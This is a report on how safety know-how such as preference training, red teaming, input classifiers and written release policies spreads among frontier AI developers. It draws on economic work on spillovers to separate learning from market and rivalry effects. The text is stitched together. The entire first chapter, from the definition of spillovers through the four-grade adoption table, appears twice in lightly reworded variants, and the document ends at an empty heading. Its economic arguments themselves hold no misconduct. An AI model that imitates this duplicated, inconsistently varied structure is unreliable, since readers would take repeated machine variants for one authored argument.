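# Measuring how safety know-how spreads between frontier AI developers, and telling it apart from competition

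## What safety know-how is and how it can pass between companies

The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models train, test and safeguard them in similar ways. This is partly because one company reads or hears about what another has worked out, and so does not have to work it out again. Economists call that benefit a knowledge spillover when the company that gains does not pay the company that produced the knowledge. Companies can also become alike through competition for customers, hiring, agreements to share information, a new law, or a change in technology that affects all of them in the same year.

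In this report, a frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly qualify, and Meta and xAI a little less clearly. Whether Chinese companies such as DeepSeek qualify depends on how "near" is defined. Even on the broadest reading, there are fewer than a dozen frontier developers.

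### One method at three companies

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows why the causes are hard to separate. In RLHF, a developer shows people pairs of outputs from a model and asks which is better. The developer then trains a second model to predict their choices, and trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly.

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea work with modern neural networks, though not yet with language models. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip. The second model's predicted rewards, summed over each clip as R₁ and R₂, gave the chance that a person would prefer the first:

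P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A simulated robot learned to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons. Three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind and two at OpenAI. The sixth, Tom Brown, is listed under Google Brain but did the work while at OpenAI, according to a footnote. Two companies therefore had the method from the start, though neither had invented its core. The paper credits earlier researchers with the basic approach and claims the scaling-up as its own contribution.

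Researchers then moved between companies. Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's team for training language models this way, left for DeepMind (Christiano, 2023, *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*). Paul Christiano took over the team, and Jan Leike succeeded him when he left at the start of 2021. Leike had come from DeepMind, where he spent four years working on human feedback and a related method (Filan, 2023, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*). In May 2024 he moved to Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic had grown out of a group that broke away from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, another of the 2017 authors, launched it in 2021, according to The Decoder.

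Anthropic published its own version of the method in April 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Amodei and Brown were co-authors. The team used data about text summaries that OpenAI researchers had made public, compared its procedure with OpenAI's InstructGPT and Google's LaMDA, and thanked Leike, then at OpenAI, for comments on the draft. The publication list on Leike's web page shows that Amanda Askell, another Anthropic co-author, was also an author of the InstructGPT paper.

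Within about five years, the method could have spread through publication, joint work, staff moves and comments from a rival's employee. Its presence at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic does not show which of these mattered. Anthropic's use of it could equally be described as one company learning from another or as some of the same people continuing their work under a new employer.

### What counts as safety know-how

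Safety know-how is knowledge that helps a developer prevent, detect or limit harm from its models. It comes in several forms:

- **Technique:** training from human preferences, as above.
- **Test method:** red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Bai and colleagues had paid workers do this in open-ended conversations, choosing the more harmful of two replies at each turn.
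- **Safeguard:** a filter on incoming requests. The same team found that a detector for unusual inputs could reject most strange and harmful requests after seeing few harmful examples, or none.
- **Organisational practice:** a written rule against releasing a model whose dangerous abilities have outrun the protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such conditions in nine of twelve companies' published policies.
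- **Lesson from a failure:** a reversed sign in the code. Researchers fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, made this mistake and got a model that wrote fluent text with the most negative sentiment it could manage. Bai and colleagues retell the episode in a footnote, as a warning of how easily a method for making models harmless could produce harmful ones.

Safety know-how is hard to separate from commercial know-how. Bai and colleagues report that preference training improved their larger models on most standard tests, and they expected it to make models more user-friendly. A company might therefore copy the technique for its commercial value and get the safety benefit too. If researchers count only which companies use the technique, they will attribute to safety learning some adoption that product competition caused.

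### Written and tacit knowledge

A reader can take written knowledge from a paper, a dataset or a piece of code. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people do not, or cannot, fully write down. In *Large language models and scientific discourse*, Collins and Thorne give the example of gravitational-wave physicists who were asked why they ignored a certain fringe paper. Their reasons rested largely on what they had picked up in conversation within a closed group of experts, so an outsider with the same journals would not have known to ignore the paper.

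AI training involves a lot of tacit knowledge. Bai and colleagues remark that experienced practitioners know many "tweaks and tricks" that only experiment reveals and that can greatly improve training. They add that they had little experience of applying reinforcement learning to large generative models and ran into instability. Two of the founding paper's authors were on the team, which suggests that staff moves may not transfer all the know-how a company needs. Tacit knowledge can also be written down with effort. The 2017 paper specifies an assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, and it reports that its way of choosing which clips to show made results worse on some tasks.

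Even written knowledge is of little use to a company that lacks the skill to apply it, which economists call absorptive capacity. For *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied nine language models similar to GPT-3. He estimated that the core team for such a model needed at least two years of collective experience in training very large language models. He also estimated that with a total computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3, while with about $10 million, roughly four people with two years' experience between them would be enough. Meta was the first to replicate it successfully, about two years after OpenAI's paper, although most of the necessary insights were public by then. Cottier ranks the cost of computing power as the main obstacle and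 expertise as the second, so missing skill accounts for only part of that delay.

Absorptive capacity, a company's ability to use outside knowledge, complicates measurement. A company with a large safety team will gain more from a rival's paper than one with a small team, and it will also produce more safety know-how of its own. Its progress after the paper appears therefore comes partly from the paper and partly from its own work, and both parts grow with the size of the team.

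### Four grades of adoption

Adoption means that a developer takes up a practice. Whether a practice has spread depends on how much evidence one demands. Testing how much models could help someone make a biological weapon is a good example, because nearly everyone claims to care about it. The counts below come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Grade | What it takes | Testing for help with biological weapons |
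|---|---|---|
| Stated | The company says that it will do it | Eleven of twelve policies list the risk; Cohere's does not |
| Documented | The company describes how it did it in a particular case | METR cites assessments by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, as examples and not as a full count |
| In use | The company does it as a matter of course, and the results affect its decisions | Policies cannot settle this; it takes internal records, staff testimony or an inspector |
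| Shown to work | Evidence shows that the practice reduces harm | Test results would have to track what a person could really do with the model's help |

Even the lowest grade is open to argument, because listing a risk is not quite a promise to test for it. METR also counted the policies that express an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do. It found seven, all of which list biological risks. The count could therefore be eleven, seven or "at least three", even before anyone has looked inside a company.

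Practices don't always move through the grades in order. A developer can run a test for years without announcing it, so a count of public statements would miss that adoption. It can also announce a test that it seldom runs. I expect the second problem to be more common in published policies, because a policy is easy to write and visible to the public.

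## What safety know-how is and how it can pass between companies

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they train, test and safeguard them in similar ways. Some of this similarity comes from learning. One company works something out, and another reads or hears about it and does not have to work it out for itself. Economists call that benefit a knowledge spillover when the company that gains does not pay the company that produced the knowledge. Companies can also become alike through hiring, agreements to share information, competition for customers, a new law, or a change in technology that affects all of them in the same year.

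A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable currently available, or close to them. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly qualify, and Meta and xAI qualify a little less clearly. Whether Chinese companies such as DeepSeek qualify depends on how close their models must be to the most capable ones. Even on the broadest reading, there are fewer than a dozen frontier developers.

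### One method at three companies

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows why the causes are hard to separate. In RLHF, a developer shows people pairs of outputs from a model and asks which is better. It trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the first model to produce outputs that the second one scores highly.

In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea work with modern neural networks, though not yet with language models. Their contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and picked the better clip. The second model's predicted rewards, summed over each clip as R₁ and R₂, gave the chance that a person would prefer the first:

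P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind and two at OpenAI. The sixth, Tom Brown, is listed under Google Brain, with a footnote saying he did the work while at OpenAI. So two companies had the method from the start, though neither had invented its core. The paper credits earlier researchers with the basic approach and claims scaling it up as its own contribution.

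Researchers then moved between companies. Paul Christiano (2023) recounts in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that Geoffrey Irving, who led OpenAI's team for training language models this way, left for DeepMind. Christiano took over the team, and Jan Leike succeeded him when he left at the start of 2021. Leike had come from DeepMind, where he spent four years working on human feedback and a related method, according to Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. In May 2024 he moved to Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). Anthropic grew out of a group that broke away from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, another of the 2017 authors, launched it in 2021, according to The Decoder.

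Anthropic published its own version of the method in April 2022, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which Amodei and Brown co-wrote. The researchers used data about text summaries that OpenAI researchers had made public, compared their procedure with OpenAI's InstructGPT and Google's LaMDA, and thanked Leike, then at OpenAI, for comments on the draft. The publication list on Leike's web page names Amanda Askell, one of the Anthropic authors, as an author of the InstructGPT paper too.

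Within about five years, the method could thus have spread through any of several routes, as there had been publication, joint work, staff moves and comments from a rival's employee. Its presence at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic does not show which of these routes mattered. Anthropic may not even be a case of one company learning from another, because one could equally say that some of the same people continued their work under a new employer.

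### What counts as safety know-how

Safety know-how is knowledge that helps a developer prevent, detect or limit harm from its models. Training from human preferences is a technique. The other forms are:

- Test methods, such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers. Bai and colleagues had paid workers do this in open-ended conversations, choosing the more harmful of two replies at each turn.
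- Safeguards, such as a filter on incoming requests. Bai and colleagues found that a detector for unusual inputs could reject most strange and harmful requests after seeing few harmful examples, or none.
- Organisational practices, such as a written rule against releasing a model whose dangerous abilities have outrun the protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found such conditions in nine of twelve companies' published policies.
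- Lessons from failures, such as a reversed sign in the code. Researchers fine-tuning GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, made this mistake and got a model that pursued negative sentiment in fluent English. Bai and colleagues retell the episode in a footnote, to show how easily a method for making models harmless could produce harmful ones.

Safety know-how is hard to separate from commercial know-how. Bai and colleagues report that preference training improved their larger models on most standard tests, and they expected it to make models more user-friendly. A company might therefore copy the technique for its sales value and also get the safety benefit. Anyone who counts only which companies use the technique will mistake some adoption driven by product competition for safety learning.

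### Written and tacit knowledge

A reader can get written knowledge from a paper, a dataset or code. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people have but do not, or cannot, fully write down. Collins and Thorne, in *Large language models and scientific discourse*, give the example of gravitational-wave physicists who explained in a 2014 study why they ignored a certain fringe paper. Their reasons rested largely on what they had picked up in conversation within a closed group of experts, so an outsider who read the same journals would not have known to ignore it.

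AI training involves plenty of tacit knowledge. Bai and colleagues say that experienced practitioners know many "tweaks and tricks" that only experiment reveals and that can greatly improve training. They had little experience of applying reinforcement learning to large generative models themselves, and they ran into instability. Two people who co-wrote the 2017 paper were on the team, so staff moves may not transfer all the know-how needed. Tacit knowledge can also be written down. Christiano and colleagues report that they assumed people answer at random 10% of the time, and that their way of choosing which clips to show made results worse on some tasks.

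Even written knowledge is of little use to a company without the skill to apply it, which economists call absorptive capacity. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied nine language models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 and estimated that the core team for such a model needed at least two years of collective experience in training very large language models. He also estimated that with a total computing budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3, while with about $10 million, roughly four people with two years' experience would be enough. Meta made the first successful replication about two years after OpenAI's paper, although most of the necessary insights were public. Missing skill does not explain all of that delay, because Cottier ranks expertise as the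 second-largest obstacle, after the cost of computing power.

Absorptive capacity, a company's ability to learn from and use outside knowledge, complicates measurement. A company with a large safety team will probably gain more from a rival's paper than a company with a small one, and it will also produce more know-how of its own. Its progress after the paper appears then comes partly from the paper and partly from its own work, and both contributions grow with the size of the team.

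### Four grades of adoption

Adoption means a developer takes up a practice, and whether a practice "has spread" depends on how much evidence of adoption one requires. One example is testing how much models could help someone make a biological weapon. The counts below come from METR's December 2025 comparison.

| Grade | What it takes | Testing for help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The company says that it will do it | Eleven of twelve policies list the risk; Cohere's does not |
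| Documented | The company describes how it did it in a particular case | METR cites assessments by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, as examples and not as a full count |
| In use | The company does it as a matter of course, and the results affect its decisions | Policies cannot settle this; it takes internal records, staff testimony or an inspector |
| Shown to work | Evidence shows that the practice reduces harm | Test results would have to track what a person could really do with the model's help, and the company would have to act on them |

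Even the lowest grade is open to dispute, since listing a risk is not quite a promise to test for it. METR also counted seven policies that express an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what the model can do, and all seven list biological risks. The count is therefore eleven, seven or "at least three", depending on the criterion, even before anyone examines what happens inside the companies.

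A practice does not have to pass through the grades in order. A developer can run a test for years without announcing it, so a count of public statements would miss the adoption. It can also announce a test that it seldom runs. For published policies, announcing without following through is probably the bigger problem, because a policy is easy to write and show.

### The possible routes

Cottier described four mechanisms by which GPT-3-like models spread. In open publication, the developer releases the model itself. In replication, another group trains a copy from scratch that performs nearly as well. In incremental research, a group makes a small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same result independently. Until Meta released its replica in May 2022, incremental research was the main way anyone outside OpenAI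 got such a model.

His subject was models, code, data and algorithms. Safety know-how is often a habit or a judgement, so the list of routes has to be longer:

- Publication: a company releases a paper, dataset or code, and others use it as it stands or rework it.
- Joint research: employees of two companies do a project together.
- Staff moves: a researcher changes employer and takes tacit knowledge along.
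- Informal contact: researchers comment on each other's drafts or talk at conferences.
- Agreed exchange: companies share information on set terms, directly or through an industry body.
- Shared third parties: an evaluator or contractor works for several developers and carries methods between them.
- Observation: a company studies a rival's product, or simply learns that something is possible.
- Leaks and theft: information gets out against the owner's will. Cottier set these aside because they did not seem to have mattered for the models he studied.

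Independent discovery and common causes belong on no such list, because nothing passes between the companies, yet from outside the result looks the same.

Observation deserves more weight than it may first seem to. Cottier judged that DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, and lacked only the realisation of how useful it would be. He ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that sped up imitation. Observation may be less effective at spreading safety know-how, because a new ability makes a striking demonstration, while a good safeguard prevents harm and so gives a rival much less to notice.

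### Why the separation matters

Suppose that a test for dangerous behaviour would cost one company $10 million to develop and would prevent $8 million of harm to that company and $4 million to each of two others. The test would save the three companies $16 million in total, but its developer would lose $2 million, so the company does not develop it. If the benefits to other companies are large and those companies pay nothing for them, companies left to themselves will do too little safety research, and there is a case for public funding or shared costs. Exclusive rights, the usual way to let inventors earn money from their inventions, would fit poorly here because companies that declined to pay would go without the test.

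Rivalry may call for a different policy. A company that adds a safeguard because business customers have seen it at a competitor does not need a subsidy. A company that cuts its testing short to release first already knows how to test, so more published knowledge will not help. A rule that binds all the competitors might give it time to finish testing.

Rivalry can also block the routes by which safety know-how passes between companies. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that the overall level of safety could fall if developers came to treat alignment, the work of making models behave as intended, as a commercial moat (an advantage that keeps competitors out). They wanted developers to keep alignment data separate from commercial data and share it openly. They had released their own helpfulness data, so they were defending their company's practice, but the mechanism they describe is still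 plausible.

### Counterfactuals, confounders and instruments

A counterfactual is what would have happened without the thing under study. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 and the research behind it, another group would have made the discovery about six months later, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. This estimate is an informed judgement about capabilities, not safety. Christiano wrote that it became more and more certain over time that somebody would have developed the method of learning from human preferences anyway. If he is right, the 2017 paper let other companies have the method sooner, and the benefit depends on how many months it saved and what harm would have occurred in those months without the method.

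A confounder is a third factor that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect, making them look connected. Model size may be one in the history of training on human preferences. Bai and colleagues found that preference training made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) worse at other tasks, while larger models mostly improved. Companies that began training larger models at around the same time would all have found the method more attractive, even if none had read another's papers.

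An instrument is a source of variation that changes one company's research but affects the other company only through that research. For example, a public body could award computing time for safety research by lottery. The winner would do more research for reasons unrelated to its rivals, so if the rivals' safeguards then improved, the winner's research would be the likely cause. The lottery stops being an instrument if the winner can also use the computing time to build a better product, because rivals may then be responding to the product. The departure of Amodei's group from OpenAI would more clearly fail as an instrument, because it changed who did safety research at OpenAI but also created and staffed Anthropic.

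## What makes a benefit a knowledge spillover rather than a market effect

A developer's research can affect a rival by teaching it something or by changing the prices, wages or customers the rival faces. Economists began arguing over this distinction in the 1920s, because the case for government intervention often depends on it.

### Effects on production and effects on prices

In *Two Concepts of External Economies*, Scitovsky (1954) distinguished two kinds of external economies, which are gains that a company gets from events outside its control. A technological external economy directly increases what the company can produce from its inputs. A pecuniary one acts through prices, as when a supplier becomes more efficient and its customers' costs fall.

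The usual example of the technological kind is an apple grower whose neighbour keeps bees. The bees help the apple grower, who pays nothing for them. Lagueux, in *Learning from the debate on externalities*, describes how economists of the 1950s and 1960s wrote this down. They listed the inputs that a company pays for, then a semicolon, then the influences that it does not pay for:

x₁ = F(l₁, c₁, …; x₂, l₂, …)

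Here x₁ is the output of company 1, l₁ and c₁ are its labour and capital, and x₂ and l₂ are the output and labour of company 2. A rival's published method of testing for dangerous behaviour belongs after the semicolon, because it changes what company 1 can do with the staff it has. If the rival hires so many researchers that salaries rise, company 1 pays more for labour, but the function F stays the same.

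Economists came to treat only technological externalities as a problem for markets. In the debate that Lagueux recounts, Ellis and Fellner pointed out that when a growing industry drives up the price of an input, the owners of that input gain what the buyers lose, and society uses up no extra resources. Margolis, writing about network effects, likewise does not count pecuniary externalities as market failures.

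Cheung (1973) studied beekeeping in the state of Washington and pointed out that American farmers and beekeepers had long made contracts with each other routinely. Bees were therefore a poor example of an unpaid benefit, and economists had taught them as one without checking whether anybody paid. Similarly, when one AI developer uses another's method, that does not show what the other received in return.

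### Griliches on borrowed ideas and cheap inputs

In *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, an essay first published in 1992, Griliches (1998) complained that researchers often confused two things by calling both "spillovers". In *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D*, Foster-McGregor and Mohnen (2023) call them knowledge spillovers and rent spillovers, and credit the distinction to Griliches's work from 1979.

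In a rent spillover, a company buys an input that somebody else's research has improved, and pays less than the improvement is worth. In Griliches's example, manufacturers made computers far better, but competition stopped them from charging for all of the improvement, so the industries that bought many computers became more productive. Griliches regarded this as a measurement problem. If official price statistics fully reflected quality, the gain would appear in the computer industry, where the research took place.

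For Griliches, a knowledge spillover is an idea that one research team borrows from another's results. Such borrowing need not depend on how much the teams' industries buy from each other. Makers of photographic equipment and scientific instruments, for example, may trade little and still learn a great deal from each other because they work on similar problems.

Suppose a testing company sells a developer a tool for $100,000, and the tool saves the developer $300,000 in staff time. The developer's $200,000 gain is a rent spillover, since it didn't have to learn how the tool works. If its staff then study the tool and use what they learn to design a better test of their own, the additional gain from that test is a knowledge spillover.

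Griliches's distinction usually gives the same answer as Scitovsky's, but the two can differ when a tool is free. A free tool's benefit doesn't pass through a price, so it is technological in Scitovsky's sense. But if the user learns nothing from the tool, they haven't borrowed an idea, so the benefit isn't a knowledge spillover in Griliches's sense.

### A test with three conditions

Taken together, these distinctions give a test that a researcher can apply to a particular benefit. It is a knowledge spillover if it meets three conditions:

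1. Knowledge passed from the developer that produced it to the developer that benefited.
2. The knowledge changed what the recipient could do.
3. The recipient did not pay the producer what the knowledge was worth.

The first condition rules out effects that work only through prices, discoveries that two companies make separately, and a company's use of products it learns nothing from. The second rules out a paper whose contents the reader already knew or lacked the skill to apply. The second condition concerns what a company *could* do because a developer may learn a better test and never run it, in which case it has gained an ability but the public is no safer.

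The third condition allows for part payment. Lööf (2022), in *What prevents spillovers from the pool of knowledge?*, distinguishes knowledge transfer, where the recipient pays roughly a market price, from knowledge spillover, where it pays nothing or too little. If the knowledge is worth V to the recipient and the recipient pays the producer P, the spillover is V − P. A developer that pays $2 million for a method worth $5 million to it has received a spillover of $3 million.

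If one developer affects another through prices, wages, customers or contracts, the effect is market-mediated. It is a rivalry effect if it arises because the two compete for the same customers or for the lead.

| Case | Did knowledge pass? | Did it change what the recipient could do? | Was the producer unpaid? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free paper published to attract recruits | Yes | Yes, if the reader has the skill to use it | Yes, by rival readers | Knowledge spillover |
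| A safety classifier released openly | Only if the recipient learns from it | Yes | Yes | Knowledge spillover if the recipient learns how it works; otherwise a free input |
| A contractor that serves two developers | Yes | Usually | Depends on who devised the method | Knowledge spillover if the first developer devised it and got nothing for its reuse |
| Training on a rival's outputs to copy safe behaviour | In part | Yes | Largely; any fee pays for access | Probably a knowledge spillover |
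| A price cut that leaves a rival less money for safety | No | It changed the budget, not the knowledge | Does not arise | Rivalry effect |
| A wrong lesson that spreads | A false belief passed | Yes, for the worse | Yes | Harm outside the market, to be counted as a negative |

### Where the verdicts are open to doubt

The free paper meets the test even though its publisher had a selfish motive. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Local Innovation Systems*, a critical survey of spillover research, Breschi and Lissoni (2001) note that companies may publish to interest potential research partners. Publishing to attract recruits is similar. The publisher benefits when recruits join, but rivals can read the paper without giving anything in return.

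The publisher's reward matters for policy. In the previous section's example, a company would lose $2 million by developing a test worth $4 million to each of two others. If publishing the test also brought in recruits worth $3 million, the developer would gain $1 million overall and would do the work. The other two companies would still receive $8 million in free benefits, so a large spillover can exist without any shortage of research.

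It is hard to decide what counts as knowledge in the case of the open classifier, a second model that checks requests or answers for danger. A developer can download it and put it in front of its own model without learning anything about how to build a classifier. That developer will have to wait for someone else to update the classifier when a new kind of attack appears, whereas one that studies the training data and accompanying paper can make the update itself. A count of downloads would not distinguish between these two developers.

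The contractor is harder to classify because the answer depends on private agreements. Suppose developer A designs a test for deception and hires a contractor to run it, and the contractor later runs a similar test for developer B. B receives a spillover from A, because B pays the contractor for a test that A invented. If the contractor invented the test, B's fee goes to the inventor, and there may be little or no spillover. Or A may have let the contractor reuse the test in return for a lower fee, in which case A received some payment. An outside observer would have trouble telling these three arrangements apart, since in each one the same contractor runs similar tests for both companies.

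A developer can copy from a rival's outputs by sending the rival's model a large number of prompts, collecting the answers, and training its own model to imitate them. If the rival's model refuses dangerous requests, the copy may also refuse them. The closest parallel in older industries is reverse engineering, which Breschi and Lissoni list among the ways firms learn their competitors' secrets. The copying company may pay for access to the rival's model, but the fee is unlikely to reflect what the rival spent on making the model refuse. It is less clear how much knowledge passes. The copying company does not have to find out why the rival's model refuses, or how to train a model to refuse something new, so it may not gain the skill to maintain the safeguard it has copied.

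A price cut is easy to classify as a market effect, but it can harm society in a way that pecuniary effects are usually thought not to. If a developer halves its prices and a rival has to follow, customers gain what the rival loses in revenue, and Ellis and Fellner would see no loss to society. But suppose the rival then dismisses half of its testing team, whose work also protected people who are not its customers. Those people now bear more risk without having taken part in any transaction. That added risk is a real externality, even though no knowledge has passed between the developers. The term "rivalry effect" describes only how the price cut acts, and the damage could still be larger than the benefit of many spillovers.

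Wrong lessons can spread between companies in the same way as right ones. One company might report that a filter stops nearly all dangerous requests after testing it only on clumsy ones, and others might then adopt the filter and drop their slower checks. Lagueux notes that Pigou, whose 1920 work started much of the debate, included disservices as well as services among the effects for which nobody pays. A spillover is by definition a benefit, so this case is not one, but a researcher who leaves it out will overstate the value of shared knowledge. Counting adoptions of the filter would make the error worse, because each one would look like a success.

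### Breschi and Lissoni's critique

Researchers seldom see the payments or conversations needed to apply the test. They usually observe that one organisation did research and that another, close to it, later did better. In work on geography, Breschi and Lissoni examined how researchers get from that observation to a claim of spillover. In a well-known 1989 study, Adam Jaffe found that US states with more university research in a technological area also had more patents in it, after allowing for private research and the size of the state. Many economists took such results as evidence that knowledge leaked from universities to nearby firms.

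Breschi and Lissoni break the reasoning down into three premises and a conclusion.

Some critics of spillover research accept that knowledge flows from those who produce it to other firms, and that such flows may be very important in drawing firms together, but object that researchers don't specify how the knowledge travels. A university can help local firms by training graduates they hire, selling them advice, or testing their products for a fee, but in each case the knowledge reaches the firms through a market.

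Breschi and Lissoni question the assumption that knowledge is a public good, meaning one that people cannot easily be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. They argue that people decide how open knowledge will be. They cite an example from Cornes and Sandler in which a loaf of bread, normally a private good, takes on some features of a public good when a collective bakery divides its output equally among the workers. Knowledge can become more like a private good when its owners sell it, or when they share it only within a circle whose members owe one another favours, so that even outsiders nearby get nothing.

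Breschi and Lissoni argue that much scientific knowledge is tacit because specialists, when they write to each other, leave out whatever their colleagues already know. A colleague on another continent can therefore understand what a neighbour outside the field cannot. This challenges the usual account, which holds that tacit knowledge stays local because people can pass on unwritten skill only face to face. That account is also hard to reconcile with the claim that knowledge is a public good, because knowledge that only a trained circle can understand is not freely available to everyone nearby.

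We cannot conclude that firms near a source of research do better because of a spillover if the premises behind that inference are doubtful. Breschi and Lissoni add that the measures were crude. Two people in one US state may never meet. One of Jaffe's technological areas combined electronics, optics and nuclear technology, so two organisations in it might have had little to teach each other. Jaffe himself had warned that his study did not model how spillovers happen.

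The critique also applies to frontier developers, for whom working on the same problem matters more than being near each other. If one company adopts a safeguard soon after another company working on the same problem describes it, the timing does not by itself show that the adopter learned from the other for free.

### When a sale and a spillover leave the same data

Breschi and Lissoni's central objection is that market transactions can produce the data that researchers read as spillovers. Suppose that developer A devises a better way of testing for dangerous behaviour, and that the method is worth $5 million to developer B. Consider three possible histories:

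| What happened | B's payment to A | Spillover to B | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| B read about the method in A's free paper | $0 | $5 million | A did research, then B's tests improved |
| B bought the method at a low price | $2 million | $3 million | The same |
| B bought the method at its full value | $5 million | $0 | The same |

A statistical study that related A's research to B's later tests would find the same connection in all three cases. More such data would make the estimate more precise but would not help show whether B paid.

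What looks like a knowledge spillover can instead be the result of contracts. Zucker, Darby and their co-authors found that biotechnology firms innovated more when leading scientists at local universities published more articles. But when they separated out the articles that the scientists had written with a firm's own researchers, the remaining articles explained almost none of the firms' success. Breschi and Lissoni conclude that the earlier evidence of a general spillover came from failing to account for the contracts between individual scientists and firms.

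In a 1995 survey, Edwin Mansfield asked corporate research managers which academics had helped develop their companies' products. The academics named most often usually had more industry funding than average, had long consulted for the companies, and had taught students who later worked there.

Under Lööf's definition, a benefit that involves a contract can still be a spillover, because the contract shows that the recipient paid something but not that it paid the full value. Griliches thought that the producer of an idea can usually capture only a tiny fraction of what the idea is worth to society. If so, the second row of the table may be a common case, and a researcher who excludes every benefit that involves a contract will miss real spillovers.

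Buyers in most markets pay less than a thing is worth to them, or they would have no reason to buy. If every such gain on a sale of knowledge counts as a spillover, then nearly every consultancy produces spillovers. A strict reader of Scitovsky would also object that these gains pass through a market. It seems best to report paid and unpaid flows separately, and to treat any value the buyer gets above the price paid as a doubtful case.

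Breschi and Lissoni show that the usual data cannot separate the explanations, but not that spillovers are small. Their strongest evidence is the biotechnology result, because Zucker and Darby's group observed the links directly. That result comes from the industry's early years, when few people could repeat the key techniques and a firm had to deal with the scientists themselves. Frontier AI developers have published more usable detail than was available then. The benefit Anthropic's researchers got from OpenAI's public data on text summaries, described in the previous section, fits the test well. The benefit from employing two researchers who co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences fits less easily, because Anthropic's wages may count as payment for their knowledge.

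### The argument that developers undersupply safety research

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, applies the economic case for subsidising research to AI safety. That case combines the previous section's argument about unpaid benefits with the point that a company has to pay for research upfront, whatever comes of it. Trout argues that safety research fits this pattern because it mostly produces intangible assets, such as algorithms, and economists find that spillovers are more common for intangible assets than for others.

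Trout "strongly" suspects an undersupply of safety research, but limits the claim to exploratory work. Much safety research makes small improvements to established techniques, and Trout includes refining training from human feedback in this category. Many experts doubt that such improvements will be enough for more capable systems and want developers to look for new foundations. Trout accepts that nobody knows how much research of each kind AI will need.

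As a remedy, Trout favours compulsory insurance against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer that the developers own together. The insurer would fund safety research that benefits all its members, so less of the value would go to companies that had not contributed. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is active in AI insurance, and states that the company did not fund the research. The argument about undersupply does not depend on this remedy, and Trout also considers public grants essential.

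Some of the premises are better measured than others. Economists have measured the gap between what research returns to society and what it returns to the company that pays for it. *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry* (2013) estimates that, among US firms, the return to society is at least twice the return to the company. The claim that intangible assets spill over more also rests on economic research, but that research covers intangible assets in general. Trout infers the spillovers from safety research from the kind of asset it produces. The inference is reasonable, but it gives no figure for how much one frontier developer gains from another's safety work.

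Spillovers don't necessarily reduce the amount of research either. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that spillovers within an industry may encourage research, because a company must do its own to use what others discover. Aghion notes that this increase is relative to a world with no knowledge spillovers. Companies could therefore do more research than they would in that world and still do less than would be best for society.

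Some of the benefit may also return to the producer. Lööf describes a study by Yang, Phelps and Steensma of 87 telecommunications equipment makers, which found that a firm innovated more when other firms had built a larger body of knowledge on its work, and when that knowledge was close to what the firm already knew. If safety research works similarly, a developer that publishes a test may later learn from rivals' improvements to it. But telecommunications firms sell what they invent, and a developer may gain less from an improved safeguard that customers never notice.

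Safety research also differs from most commercial research in that a company can gain when its rivals use the results. Trout writes that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators realised they were "hostages of each other", because one plant's failure damaged all their reputations. A frontier developer in the same position would have a reason to give away its safety know-how and some reason to produce it. But it could also save money by relying on its rivals' care, and Trout expects this temptation to be strong.

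To measure the undersupply, a researcher would need to estimate V − P for each company that used a piece of safety research. They would also need to estimate what the producer gained from recruits, reputation and rivals' improvements, and how much more research the producer would have done if the other beneficiaries had shared the cost.

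## What publications and citations reveal about the flow

Outsiders seldom learn what one developer paid another for its knowledge, but they can see whose work each developer cites. A citation suggests that the author knew of the earlier work and thought it relevant. Economists first used citations in this way with patents, because a patent lists earlier patents and gives its inventors' addresses. Developers describe most of their safety know-how in papers and reports rather than patents, so the method needs some adapting.

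### Comparing citations with controls

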